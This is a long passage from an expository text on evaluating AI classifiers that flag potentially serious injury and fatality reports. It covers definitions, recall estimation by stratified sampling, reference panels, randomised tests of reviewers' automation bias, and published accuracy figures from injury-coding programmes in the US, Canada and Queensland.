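EEI responded to the disagreement with the Safety Classification and Learning (SCL) model, a set of decision rules. Its working group concluded that analysts should stop asking whether an event could have been serious. With enough imagination the answer is always yes, since even a trip on level ground can kill someone who lands badly. Analysts should ask whether a serious injury was the most likely outcome. The rules turn this into four questions:

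- Was high energy present, meaning more than 500 foot-pounds (about 680 joules)?
- Was there a high-energy incident, meaning that the energy was released and a worker touched it or, with a clear way out, was within 6 feet (1.8 metres) of it?
- Did anyone suffer a serious injury?
- Was there a direct control, meaning a safeguard aimed at that energy source that works even if someone makes a mistake?

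An event is a PSIF if the answers to the four questions are yes, yes, no and no, in that order. Machine guards and fall-arrest systems are direct controls, but training, warning signs and ordinary hard hats are not. The fall in which a harness caught the worker therefore belongs in a separate class called "capacity", which resolves the group's disagreement about that case.

The wrench that fell twelve metres from the scaffold had 59 joules of energy, less than a tenth of the required amount, so the event is "low-severity" however close the labourer was. Under the VelocityEHS guide, it seemed to be a PSIF. So whether a reviewer who rejects the model's flag on the wrench is correcting a mistake or making one depends on which rules apply.

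If the fitter had dropped a 6 kg steel clamp from the same height, the energy would have been about 706 joules. The clamp would have landed within 6 feet of the labourer. A hard hat doesn't count as a direct control, so unless there was a direct control in place, the event would be a PSIF. But the supervisor gave the height as "approx. 12 metres". If it was actually 11 metres, the energy would have been about 647 joules, too little to qualify, so a one-metre error would change the classification. If there had been netting above the walkway, someone would also have to judge whether it could have stopped a clamp of that weight. Hallowell accepts that assessing a control may require assumptions and asks investigators to document them.

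The threshold itself is doubtful. Hallowell treats 500 foot-pounds (about 680 joules) as the point above which a serious injury is the most likely outcome, but an appendix to the same document puts that point at 1,500 joules. The clamp's energy is between 500 and 1,500 joules, a range for which the appendix lists medical treatment or lost work time as most likely.

After working through 40 real cases, the group reached about 95% agreement when its members followed the definitions carefully. The same people wrote the rules and refined them on those cases, so the result is encouraging but not an independent test. Safety staff who had no part in the work might agree less often.

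Better agreement also doesn't make the answers correct. Most of the surveyed practitioners answered that the tool that was never dropped and the one that the lanyard caught with no barrier below were both PSIFs, but neither is under the SCL rules. The tool that fell to the ground qualifies only if a worker was close enough, and the case description leaves that out. A slide in Edison Electric Institute's *The Power to Prevent Serious Injuries and Fatalities* (2020) reads: "There is no 'right answer' only what we can agree upon". An employer therefore has to settle its definition of a PSIF before it can count how often reviewers accept wrong predictions.

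### Mistakes that people and models share

Even with a settled definition, experts and models may misjudge the same reports. He and Schonlau (2021), in *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions*, looked for this in three sets of survey answers. One question asked what a patient should do when his doctor wants to see him in two weeks but the receptionist has no appointments for a month. Two people coded every answer, and an expert or a group discussion resolved their disagreements. The researchers then trained two types of classifier on the resolved codes, using only which words and short phrases each answer contained.

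The researchers sorted the test answers by how likely the classifiers were to get them wrong and divided them into about 30 groups per set. They calculated every coder's error rate in each group and correlated those rates across the groups.

| Survey question | Correlation between the two people | Correlations between a person and a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Joe's appointment | 0.29 | 0.44 to 0.89 |
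| Happiness | 0.65 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| Democracy | 0.40 | 0.31 to 0.53 |

The classifiers made more mistakes than the people did, but classifiers and people had trouble with the same groups of answers about as often as two people did. The method probably understates how much the two people had in common, because groups based on the classifiers' difficulties can hide answers that only people find hard. It also doesn't show whether people and classifiers made the same mistakes within those groups, since with seven or ten categories to choose from, they could have given different wrong codes. A PSIF label has only two values, so an expert and a model that both misjudge a report must have given the same wrong answer.

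The result is old for this field. The classifiers miscoded "stay home", which both people got right, because the words hadn't appeared in the training answers. A current language model probably wouldn't fail for that reason.

More recent evidence is less direct. *Identification of Potentially Misclassified Crash Narratives using Machine Learning* (2025) compared experts with newer language models on crash reports that might have been misclassified. The best model agreed with one expert on 73% of the reports, and the closest pair of experts agreed on 74%. But these figures measure agreement, and an expert and a model can agree because both are right. A direct repeat of He and Schonlau's analysis with today's models is hard to find.

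There is still reason to expect experts and models to make the same mistakes on incident reports, because better language skills can't supply missing facts. Given only "Wrench dropped. No injury.", an expert and a model might independently conclude that the event was harmless. A reference panel given only those four words might make the same mistake, and the model's error would then count as a correct prediction.

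An analyst who ignores the errors that the reviewer and the model share will overestimate automation bias. In the first section's example, the model's influence explained only 25 of the 60 wrong predictions that the reviewer accepted. Without the blind first reading, an analyst might know only that this reviewer, working alone, mislabels 10% of all reports. An analyst who assumed that those mistakes were unrelated to the model's would expect about ten of them among the 100 reports that the model got wrong, and would attribute the other 50 acceptances to the model's influence, twice the true number. Warning the reviewer not to trust the model might prevent some of the 25 mistakes, but it would not prevent the other 35, which the reviewer would have made without seeing the prediction.

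## How random expert review is designed

A safety department can use randomness in two ways to check a model. It can randomly select reports for experts to read, which shows how often the model is wrong. It can also randomly decide whether an expert sees the model's prediction for a given report, which shows how much the prediction changes the expert's decision. People tend to call both random review, but here that term means only the first, and the second is called random assignment. A department can't learn about automation bias from random review alone.

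### Estimating recall from unflagged reports

Suppose a model flags 400 of an employer's 10,000 reports. Experts read all 400 and judge 200 to be PSIF, so precision is 50%. Recall can't be calculated from these reviews because it also depends on how many of the 9,600 unflagged reports are PSIF. It is 100% if none of them are and 20% if 800 are.

To find out, experts have to read some of the unflagged reports, chosen at random. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, a study of how to evaluate document searches such as those in lawsuits, gives the estimate:

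missed PSIF = unflagged reports × (PSIF in the sample ÷ reports in the sample)

recall = PSIF flagged ÷ (PSIF flagged + missed PSIF)

A stratified estimate treats the flagged and unflagged reports as separate groups, or strata, so experts can read a different fraction of each. If experts read a random 600 of the 9,600 unflagged reports and find 3 PSIF, each sampled report represents 16 unflagged reports, and the estimated number of missed PSIF is 48. With 200 PSIF among the flagged reports, the estimated recall is 200/248, or about 81%.

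Three reports are too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95% interval for 3 in 600 runs from 0.10% to 1.45%, which means between about 10 and 140 missed PSIF. The experts read every flagged report, so the 200 PSIF found there are a full count and only the number of misses is uncertain. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) explain in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that in this situation the two limits can be put directly into the recall formula. The limits give 200/340 and 200/210, so recall lies between 59% and 95%.

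The common shortcut for a confidence interval, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, fails with so few cases. Here it would put the lower limit for missed PSIF below zero and the upper limit for recall above 100%. When Webber used it to recalculate the results of a 2009 document-search competition, he got an upper limit of 107% for one team's recall. He advises against such intervals and recommends calculating how plausible each possible number of missed documents is, given the sample. For the 10,000 reports, this method would give a slightly narrower range than the exact interval.

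A small sample can also overstate the model's recall. If the model missed 48 PSIF and the experts read only 100 unflagged reports, they will find none about 60% of the time, and the estimated recall will then be 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own system therefore have an incentive to read fewer reports. Reporting the interval removes this incentive, because finding none in 100 reports is compatible with a recall as low as 37%.

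### How many reports to read, and which

Wei and his co-authors aimed to estimate the rate of misses to within 20% of its true value, with 95% probability. If the rate were 0.5%, experts would have to read about 6,400 of the 9,600 unflagged reports, which defeats the purpose of having a model. Reading 2,400 and finding 12 PSIF reports would narrow the range for recall to roughly 70% to 89%. An employer that can't review 2,400 at once could review 200 a month for a year and pool the results, as long as nobody changes the model or the threshold that year.

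Experts can also read a larger share of the reports that the model nearly flagged, where misses are likely to be concentrated. With 600 readings, for example, they could read 300 of the 1,200 reports that scored just below the threshold and 300 of the 8,400 that scored lower.

| Unflagged reports | Total | Read | PSIF found | Reports each one stands for | Estimated missed PSIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
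| Just below the threshold | 1,200 | 300 | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| Lower scores | 8,400 | 300 | 1 | 28 | 28 |
| All | 9,600 | 600 | 10 | | 64 |

The estimated recall is 200/264, or 76%. Without the weights in the fifth column, an analyst would multiply the 10 PSIF reports among the 600 reviewed by 16, get 160 misses, and estimate recall at 56%.

The one low-scoring PSIF in this sample accounts for 28 of the 64 estimated misses. If the experts had drawn a harmless report instead, the estimated recall would have been 85%. The estimate is this sensitive because each group's sampling variance is weighted by the square of the group's share of all reports, as *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) explains. Low-scoring reports make up seven-eighths of the unflagged reports and contribute about 85% of the variance, so with an even split the experts read too many reports near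 the threshold. The best split allocates readings in proportion to each group's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of the group's reports that are PSIF. Here, that is about 180 reports near the threshold and 420 low-scoring ones.

Nobody knows p beforehand, so Wei and colleagues estimate it from a small pilot sample in each group. They add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to every pilot so that a group with no positives still gets some readings. They tested this on about 1.7 million online comments that were already labelled, using a language model's scores to form the groups. The best version needed up to 50% fewer readings than a simple random sample. A poor scoring model would have saved fewer readings but would not have biased the estimate, because a person labels every sampled item. Every report needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot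 correct for reports that could never be drawn.

When there are too many flagged reports to read in full, experts have to divide a limited number of readings between estimating recall and estimating precision. Webber found that taking a fifth of the sample from the flagged group and the rest from the unflagged group gives close to the narrowest interval for recall, but leaves too few flagged documents for a good estimate of precision. Random checks also have to stay separate from checks of doubtful cases. *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System* (Mukhi, McFaull and colleagues, 2025) describes a Canadian hospital programme whose software offers both kinds of check.

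### Who decides what was right

All these calculations assume that the experts classify the sampled reports correctly. When events are rare, even a small error rate can badly distort the estimate. An expert who mistakes one harmless report in 200 for a PSIF will find about three "missed" PSIF in a sample of 600 even if the model has missed none. The employer would then report a recall of 81% instead of 100%. Conversely, each PSIF that the expert overlooks in the sample lowers the estimate of misses by 16.

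The reference labels should not be set by the reviewers whose decisions the employer wants to measure, or by the people who built the model. A panel usually sets them instead. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes how a panel of experts at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics recoded 1,000 sampled cases to provide such labels. For PSIF, the panel needs to settle on a definition before it starts. It also needs somebody who knows the site, because it may otherwise misread a report, for example by mistaking a cargo container for a tin of paint.

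In double reading, two experts label each report independently and a third settles the disagreements. This catches many slips. In the previous section's example, experts A and B disagreed on 50 of 1,000 reports, so the third expert would review only those 50. Double reading won't catch a mistake that both experts make, which may well happen if the narrative leaves out the height of a fall. The panel can reduce such errors by phoning the site, or it can mark the report "cannot tell" and leave it out of the error rates, as long as the employer also states how many reports were left out.

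The third reader, or adjudicator, can bring automation bias into the reference labels. An adjudicator who sees "model: not PSIF, expert: PSIF" may side with the model, as any reviewer might, and if the model is wrong, its error would then count as a correct prediction. It is better to show the adjudicator the report alone, or the two labels in random order without their sources. Written reasons should also be left out if their style would reveal which label came from the model.

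Hiding the source doesn't help if the adjudicator sees only the reports on which the reviewer and the model disagree, because settling those can raise the model's measured accuracy but never lower it. In the first section's table, the reviewer accepted 930 of the model's 1,000 predictions and rejected 70. An employer that took the reviewer's decisions as the truth would put the model's accuracy at 93%. If a perfect adjudicator then reviewed the 70 disagreements, they would find that the model was right in 30 of them, and its measured accuracy would rise to 96%. Its true accuracy was 90%, because the reviewer had accepted 60 wrong predictions that nobody checked again.

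The adjudicator therefore also needs to review some of the agreements, mixed in with the disagreements. A random fifth of the 930 agreements would be 186 reports, including about 12 of the 60 shared errors, and multiplying the number of errors found by five would estimate the total. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements to detect reviewers who rubber-stamp.

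### One hundred fatality narratives

Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, used an inexpensive version of this design in highway construction. They trained small neural networks on severe-injury reports from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The networks coded the event, the source of injury, the nature of injury and the part of the body, and predicted whether the worker was hospitalised and whether there was an amputation. The researchers wanted to know whether the networks would also work on 1,197 narratives of fatal accidents, which had no codes in this scheme to compare against. They drew 100 of the narratives at random, and one of the researchers labelled them blind, before the team had analysed any model's output.

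The networks agreed with the author on 54% of events, 62% of sources, 60% of natures and 69% of body parts. Each figure is based on 100 narratives, so it is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The researchers call these figures agreement and say they could not measure accuracy, because nobody had established the correct codes.

The network's accuracy for amputation was 98.9% on test reports from the collection used in training. It predicted 39 amputations among the fatalities, but the author found none. A general-purpose language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answered "no" every time and scored 100%. As Smetana and colleagues note, that score gives no evidence that the model can detect an amputation, because the sample contained none. The same thing can easily happen with PSIF. A random sample of 100 reports that includes no PSIF can reveal false flags but can't measure recall.

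One rater who is also an author can establish enough to expose a gross failure. The random draw means that the 100 narratives fairly represent the 1,197, so the team could not have picked easy ones. Blind labelling prevents the models' answers from influencing the author's. A count of 39 amputations against none is a gross failure even if the author overlooked one or two.

Blinded labels from a single author are not enough to interpret the network's 54% agreement on events. Some of the 46 disagreements may be the author's mistakes, and some may be narratives where two codes are defensible. If a second person had labelled the same narratives and agreed with the author on 60% of events, the network would look nearly as good as a human coder, but if they had agreed on 95%, it would look poor. Blinding also doesn't remove the author's knowledge of what the project is meant to show, or any fixed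 ideas about how the codes apply. Relabelling the narratives a month later would at least have tested whether the author was consistent. A second rater from outside the team would have been better, and labelling 100 short narratives would take a day or two.

Nobody in this study saw a prediction before labelling, so it contains no information about automation bias. That takes the other use of chance.

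### Showing the prediction on some reports and hiding it on others

In a random-assignment design, the model makes a prediction for every report, and the software stores it. For each report, the software then decides by lot whether the reviewer will see the prediction. A panel that doesn't know which reports fell into which group sets the reference labels. The analyst sorts the reports by whether the model was right and calculates two differences:

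harm = error rate with the prediction shown − error rate in blind review, where the model is wrong

benefit = error rate in blind review − error rate with the prediction shown, where the model is right

The subtraction cancels the mistakes that reviewers would have made anyway, because they make those in both groups.

In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) discuss a court experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that used a version of this design. A judge deciding whether to detain people before trial saw an algorithm's risk score only when the case number was even.

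Suppose an employer follows this design until each group contains 60 reports on which the model was wrong. Reviewers make 21 errors with the prediction shown (35%) and 12 in blind review (20%), so the estimated harm is 15 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65/60 + 0.20 × 0.80/60), or about 8 points, and the 95% interval runs from −1 to 31 points. An employer that reported "no significant automation bias" would be misreading this result, because it is consistent both with no harm and with the predictions more than doubling reviewers' error rate.

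The number of model-wrong reports needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between error rates p₁ and p₂, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With 35% and 20%, n is about 135. With 60, the chance of detecting the difference is a little under half.

If the model is wrong on one report in ten, reviewers have to work through 2,700 reports to collect 270 wrong predictions, and the panel has to label all of them because nobody knows in advance which predictions are wrong. The number of reports needed also depends on the type of error. In the collection of 10,000, half the flags were false, so 540 flagged reports would supply 270 false flags. Only about 0.5% of unflagged reports were missed PSIF, so finding 270 of them would take 54,000 unflagged reports. An ordinary employer could therefore measure errors of commission this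 way but not errors of omission. Even for false flags, the queue would need to include unflagged reports, because otherwise reviewers in the blind group could guess every prediction.

The formula also assumes that decisions are independent. If four reviewers make all the decisions and one of them accounts for most of the deference to the AI, it is hard to predict from 270 reports how a newly hired reviewer would behave, even though the sample is informative about those four. Randomly assigning reports to groups within each reviewer's queue at least prevents a careless reviewer's decisions from falling mostly in one group.

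Showing reviewers the model's prediction can add errors when the model is wrong and prevent them when it is right, so an evaluation has to count both effects. Suppose the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 reports. If showing the prediction raises reviewers' error rate on those 100 by 15 percentage points, it adds 15 errors. If it also cuts their error rate on the other 900 from 5% to 3%, it prevents 18, so reviewers make three fewer errors overall. The site still becomes more dangerous if the 15 added errors are missed PSIF and the 18 prevented errors are needless investigations.

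### Reviewers who change as they go

Reviewers may defer more to a model as they get used to it, so a trial that randomises report by report whether they see its predictions can underestimate the harm in everyday use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, model a reviewer whose tendency to follow the algorithm grows with the share of past cases on which its recommendation was visible. Suppose full exposure would eventually add 20 points to that tendency. A reviewer who sees predictions on half the reports gains only 10 of them, so a trial that measured a harm of 15 points would correspond to 25 points in everyday use, when every prediction is visible. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 had dealt with such changes in behaviour.

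The paper's alternative is to randomise reviewers instead of individual reports. Some reviewers see predictions throughout, some never do, and others start or stop partway through. Comparing reviewers who have just started with those who have never seen a prediction gives the immediate effect. Comparing long-term users with new ones gives the effect of habit, and comparing those who have just stopped with those who never started shows whether reviewers have lost skill. The design is attractive for a hospital network but needs too many reviewers for most safety departments. In the paper's simulations of growing automation bias, it needed more than 800 reviewers to estimate the overall effect on correct decisions more accurately than report-by-report randomisation when the effect of habit was moderate, and about 175 when it was strong.

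A department with a dozen reviewers could instead show the prediction on nine reports in ten. Under Wang and Baiocchi's model, the reviewers would then acquire 18 of the 20 points, and the trial would understate the harm by 2. But the blind group would be small, so detecting the difference between 35% and 20% would take about 650 reports with wrong predictions in total, instead of 270.

### Planting wrong predictions

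Natural misses are so rare that an employer may prefer to create artificial ones by taking reports that a panel has already judged to be PSIF, attaching the prediction "not PSIF" and slipping them into the queue. To measure the effect of the prediction, the employer also needs comparable PSIF reports with no prediction attached. With 135 reports in each group, it could measure errors of omission without reading 54,000 unflagged reports.

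*Human review*, published by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to check that human review is meaningful. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways of checking the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. One is a checklist, with items such as whether overseers know that they tend to trust the system too much. An overseer could satisfy that item by attending a talk. The other is to observe whether overseers detect and override wrong outputs.

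If a reviewer accepts a planted "not PSIF" on a live report, people could be left working under a scaffold with no net, so planted errors should appear only in reports of events that the site has already investigated. Reviewers might recognise an event from their own site, however. Borrowing reports from other sites would reduce that risk, but reviewers would then lack the local knowledge that normally helps them.

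The planted errors may also differ from the model's real errors, which tend to occur on vague or unusual narratives. If the employer attaches "not PSIF" to a report that plainly describes a man falling nine metres, most reviewers will notice, and the measured harm will be too low. Reusing the model's own past misses is more realistic, if the employer has collected enough of them. Where the software gives written reasons, as VelocityEHS's product does, someone has to write a plausible false argument for each planted prediction, and the measured harm will depend on how persuasive those arguments are.

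Planting errors may also change how much reviewers trust the AI. If 1,000 unflagged reports contain five natural misses, planting 50 more makes misses about ten times as common. One of Raji and Liu's models assumes that people follow an algorithm less as they see it make more mistakes. If safety experts behave like that, planted errors will make them more sceptical, and the test will understate how much they defer to the AI in normal work. They may also reject more of its correct predictions, and continue to do so after the test. Raji and Liu worked this out mathematically and did not measure it in reviewers, so the size of the effect is unknown. Planting a few errors a month over a long period would affect reviewers less than planting 50 in a week.

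### Reviewers who know about the test

People usually take more care when they know that someone is checking. A reviewer who expects planted errors may look up the height of every fall, so an announced test shows the employer what its reviewers can do. This is useful to know, but they may perform much worse on a busy day. A low rate of over-reliance in an announced test is therefore weak evidence about ordinary work. If reviewers often defer to the AI's errors even when they know about the test, that is strong evidence that they also do so in ordinary work.

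Keeping the tests secret solves this problem but damages the reviewers' goodwill, and the secret rarely lasts, because the first person to spot a planted error will tell the others. A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers that the queue will sometimes contain test reports, without saying when or which, and to promise not to use the results to discipline anyone. Blind reports, which hide the AI's prediction, need similar treatment. If predictions disappear only during a trial, reviewers can tell that a trial is under way, so the software should hide a few all year round.

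An employer can also audit decisions that reviewers made before anyone mentioned a test, since the test could not have made them more careful. The employer draws past decisions at random from the log, and a panel labels the reports without seeing the prediction or the reviewer's answer. Because the reviewers all saw the predictions, this audit shows how many wrong predictions they accepted, but not how many of the same mistakes they would have made without the predictions.

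## Injury-coding and hospital reporting programmes with measured accuracy

Some injury surveys and hospital programmes also split the work of classifying reports between models and people, and several have published accuracy figures. Most of these surveys and programmes code what happened, such as the body part injured or the type of event, which is easier to verify than what could have happened, so their accuracy figures don't apply to PSIF. They are more useful for showing which cases people review and how many of the model's mistakes those reviewers correct.

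### The US injury survey

The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects about 300,000 descriptions of work injuries a year for its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses. Measure, an economist at the Bureau, gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped while mopping a gym floor and fractured an arm. The Bureau codes this as janitor, fracture, arm, fall from slipping, and floor. There are about 1,400 codes for the source of injury alone. When people did all the coding, the first pass took an estimated 25,000 hours a year.

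That estimate comes from *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* (Measure, 2014), which also describes the Bureau's first comparison of human coders and classifiers. Three trained coders independently coded each of 1,000 cases without seeing the codes already on file, and scored a point for each match. The classifiers had learned from other codes on file for the same year. A coder therefore got no point for correcting a mistake on file, while a classifier could gain one by repeating a mistake that was common in the office's coding.

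A later test used better reference labels. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) reports that the Bureau randomly chose 1,000 cases from 2011 and sent each to three experts in different regions, who recoded it without seeing the old codes or conferring. Pairs of experts agreed on average only 70.4% of the time, and specialists in the national office settled the disagreements. The Bureau then compared the original codes and the computer's codes with the final expert codes.

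| Code | Manual process | Computer, 2019 slides | Neural network, 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 82.0% | 88.2% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.6% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.2% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Source of injury | 62.7% | 65.8% | 75.8% |

The first two columns of figures come from Measure's 2019 slides. The computer's results in the slides are close to the 2017 paper's results for logistic regression, the method the Bureau used at first. The paper's figures for the manual process differ from those in the slides by up to 1.6 points. In the paper, the neural network made 39% fewer errors than the manual process.

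In the manual process, software checked each coder's work for consistency, and regional and national staff reviewed it. Nearly half of the event codes were still wrong. Measure reports only the final accuracy, so the reviewers may have corrected many other mistakes. But several layers of review don't guarantee a correct label, even when no model is involved.

Many of the errors were in the later digits of the codes, which record finer detail. When only the first two digits had to be right, the manual process was correct on 82.1% of events, the logistic regression on 81.4% and the neural network on 86.7%. The logistic regression no longer led the manual process, but the neural network still did. A PSIF label has no finer detail to get wrong, so the two-digit figures are the closer comparison.

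Both the neural network and the manual process were less accurate on rare codes. Measure also calculated an F1 score for each code and averaged the scores, so a code used twice counts as much as one used two hundred times. For event codes, the neural network averaged 44 out of 100 and the manual process 32. The training data included other cases from 2011, the year the test cases came from, so the test can't show how accurately the network would code cases involving machines or jargon that appeared later.

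### Deciding which codes to automate

The Bureau's program, which it calls the autocoder, gives each predicted code a probability. In Measure's tests, these probabilities roughly matched how often the codes were right, so the Bureau could accept the codes with high probabilities and leave the rest for people to assign.

To find the best threshold, Measure tried values between 0 and 100%. For each one, he used the computer's code for every case above the threshold and the human code for every case below it, then compared the mixture with the reference labels. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cases score above 80%, and the computer gets 570 of them right while people get 510. Of the other 400, the computer gets 180 right and people get 200. The computer alone would be 75% accurate, people alone 71%, and the mixture 77%.

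The mixture is more accurate than the computer alone only if people do better than the computer on the cases where it is unsure. If people had got 160 of the harder 400 right, the mixture's accuracy would fall to 73%, and it would be better to let the computer code everything. Measure's slides treat whether people do better on these cases as an open question, which is reasonable because vague narratives tend to be hard for everyone.

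The human codes in this calculation dated from 2011, three years before the Bureau began using the autocoder, so no automatic suggestion could have influenced them. The estimate holds in daily work only if the people who code the uncertain cases don't see the computer's best guess. An employer could divide PSIF reports in the same way, letting the model decide the clear cases and having experts label the uncertain ones without seeing its predictions. This would prevent experts from deferring to the model, but nobody would review the cases where it was confident and wrong.

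Measure's precautions against surprises are to expand slowly, keep people involved, and hold back a sample of cases for continual reassessment. The slides include no sample size or results. A panel should set the reference labels for such a sample, because a single coder is too often wrong. If human event codes are right 52% of the time, a perfect autocoder would match them only 52% of the time and appear inaccurate. A sudden fall in the match rate from one year to the next would still be a useful warning.

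Autocoding expanded gradually at first. In 2014 the autocoder assigned 26% of occupation codes and no other codes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it assigned about 85% of all codes in 2019 and about 92% for 2021–22. The Bureau's newest figures, in *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, run to survey year 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the share assigned automatically fell from 93% to 81% for event codes and from 95% to 72% for nature codes, but rose from 83% to 89% for occupation codes. The average across all six types of code, including secondary source of injury, fell from 92% to 81%. This fall came just after the Bureau adopted revised injury codes. An earlier dip in 2020 came from coding COVID-19 cases by hand.

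These percentages measure how much of the work the autocoder does, not its accuracy. The share can rise because the model has improved or because somebody has lowered the threshold. The accuracy tests described above also predate the switch to a newer type of language model in survey year 2021.

People have reviewed automatic codes as well as coding the cases left uncoded. Measure mentions such reviews for the years up to 2015 but does not say how often the reviewers corrected a wrong code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Note to Reviewer* outlines a planned experiment on how suggested codes affect coders' accuracy and productivity.

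### Canada's hospital programme

The Canadian Hospitals Injury Reporting and Prevention Program collects forms from emergency departments. A patient or caregiver describes how the injury happened, and hospital and programme staff code the description in a system called e-CHIRPP. Coding is slow, and when the automation project began in 2019, the latest coded data were from 2017.

Mukhi and colleagues trained a neural network to assign 18 variables from the narratives. They used records from 2016 and 2017, then repeated this with nearly a million records from 2011 to 2017, holding back 20% for testing each time. They ran some tests with all codes included and others after removing missing values and "null codes", which mean the answer is unknown or doesn't apply.

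| Variable | Possible codes | Accuracy with null codes, 2 years | Accuracy without null codes, 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 8 | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Vehicle type | 13 | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| Safety equipment used | 3 | 79.8% | 92.4% |
| Direct cause | 861 | 71.3% | 79.1% |
| First contributing factor | 861 | 70.8% | 74.1% |
| Fourth contributing factor | 861 | 40.7% | 28.7% |
| Fifth contributing factor | 861 | 50.0% | 33.3% |

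Null codes inflate the network's accuracy on vehicle type. They make up most of the codes, so the network can score nearly 99% mostly by recognising that the question doesn't apply. Accuracy fell to 85% when the researchers removed those records. For safety equipment, removing null codes raised accuracy from 80%, but the 80% figure is more realistic because an automatic coder in daily use also has to handle narratives that never mention safety equipment.

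The 99% figure for intent calls for the same caution, because more than 90% of all cases share one code. The paper points this out but doesn't report how many of the less common cases, such as self-harm or assault, the network coded correctly.

The scores for the fourth and fifth factors are too unstable to be very informative. Coders rarely need these fields, and in a larger collection the third, fourth and fifth factors together appeared in fewer than 1% of records. Five more years of data barely improved the other scores, which the researchers attributed to codes so rare that the network still had too few examples to learn from.

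The reference labels were codes that people had already assigned, so the accuracies measure agreement with past coders. Those coders were inconsistent, and some coded an injury at the entrance of a building as indoors while others coded it as outdoors. The researchers found this by reading a random sample of the cases counted as the network's errors. They also found that some narratives were too short to code and others mentioned both indoor and outdoor places. They did not read a random sample of the cases where the network and the coder agreed, so they would have missed any mistakes that both made.

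Mukhi and colleagues evaluated only the coding, not what happens after it. They report that the software can now select cases at random for manual checks, at a rate the programme chooses, and can flag low-confidence cases for people to review before the network is retrained. It can also flag high-confidence cases as examples of well-written narratives for staff to learn from. These features are "enabled", but the researchers describe combining automatic coding with human checks as something for the future. They don't say how many cases people have reviewed, how many wrong codes the reviewers caught, or whether reviewers see the automatic code while they decide.

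### The assumption in the early combined systems

Researchers had proposed combining people and models for injury narratives years earlier, for instance in *A practical tool for public health surveillance* (2015). In *Bayesian decision support for coding occupational injury data* (2016), Nanda, Grattan and colleagues designed a system for narratives from the US injury survey. It used two simple models, one based on single words and the other on pairs of neighbouring words. When the models agreed and their predictions were strong enough, the system assigned the code. It sent the remaining 26% of cases to a person, with the most likely codes and a table of the codes the models tended to confuse.

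The researchers estimated that the combined system would be 86.5% accurate, close to the top of the 73% to 86.8% range they give for the original manual coding. The estimate assumes well-trained coders, so it is not evidence of whether reviewers correct wrong predictions.

The overall accuracy depends on two parts:

overall accuracy = 0.74 × accuracy of the automatic codes + 0.26 × accuracy of the reviewed codes

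If "well-trained" means the reviewers are always right, the automatic codes must be about 82% accurate to give 86.5% overall. But the system's top suggestion might well be wrong on half of the reviewed cases, since these are the hard ones. If it is, and reviewers accept 60% of those wrong suggestions, they would be right on only 70% of the cases they review, and overall accuracy would fall to 79%. The calculation would still give 86.5%, because it doesn't account for how real reviewers behave.

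The list of suggestions creates a further risk. The five most likely predictions included the correct code 93% of the time. If the other 7% were all among the reviewed cases, the list would lack the correct code for 27% of those cases (7 ÷ 26), and a reviewer who always picked from the list would get that 27% wrong.

Marucci-Wellman, Corns and Lehto (2017), in *Classifying injury narratives of large administrative databases for surveillance*, compared two ways of choosing which narratives from workers' compensation claims people should classify. Sending people the 30% of narratives with the weakest predictions from a logistic regression gave an overall accuracy of 0.89. Sending them every narrative on which three models disagreed raised accuracy to 0.93, but people then had to classify 41% of the narratives.

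Part of the second system's lead may come from sending more cases to human reviewers. If the calculation counts every human code as correct, the automatic codes contribute 0.59 to the first system's total and 0.52 to the second's. If reviewers are right only 80% of the time, the totals fall to 0.83 and 0.85. If they are right less than about 64% of the time, the second system becomes less accurate than the first. Reviewers could plausibly do that badly on hard narratives, especially if the software shows them a wrong code first.

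### Queensland coders who saw the suggestions

An Australian trial came close to testing the assumption, although that wasn't its purpose. The Queensland Injury Surveillance Unit, which has fewer than two full-time coders, codes injuries from emergency departments. *Application of a Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Tool* (Catchpoole, Nanda and colleagues, 2022) describes how the unit added suggested codes to one children's hospital's records in March 2020. The software filled in a code wherever the triage nurse had left the field blank, and the coders then confirmed or changed it. Two experts later set reference codes without seeing the coders' answers.

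The paper doesn't give an over-reliance rate, but its counts are detailed enough to work one out.

| | External cause | Major injury factor | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested codes | 820 | 1,476 | 610 |
| Wrong suggestions | 127 | 237 | 19 |
| Coder corrected them | 76 | 169 | 13 |
| Coder accepted them | 46 | 41 | 3 |
| Coder changed them to another wrong code | 5 | 27 | 3 |
| Right suggestions that coders overturned | 7 | 30 | 1 |

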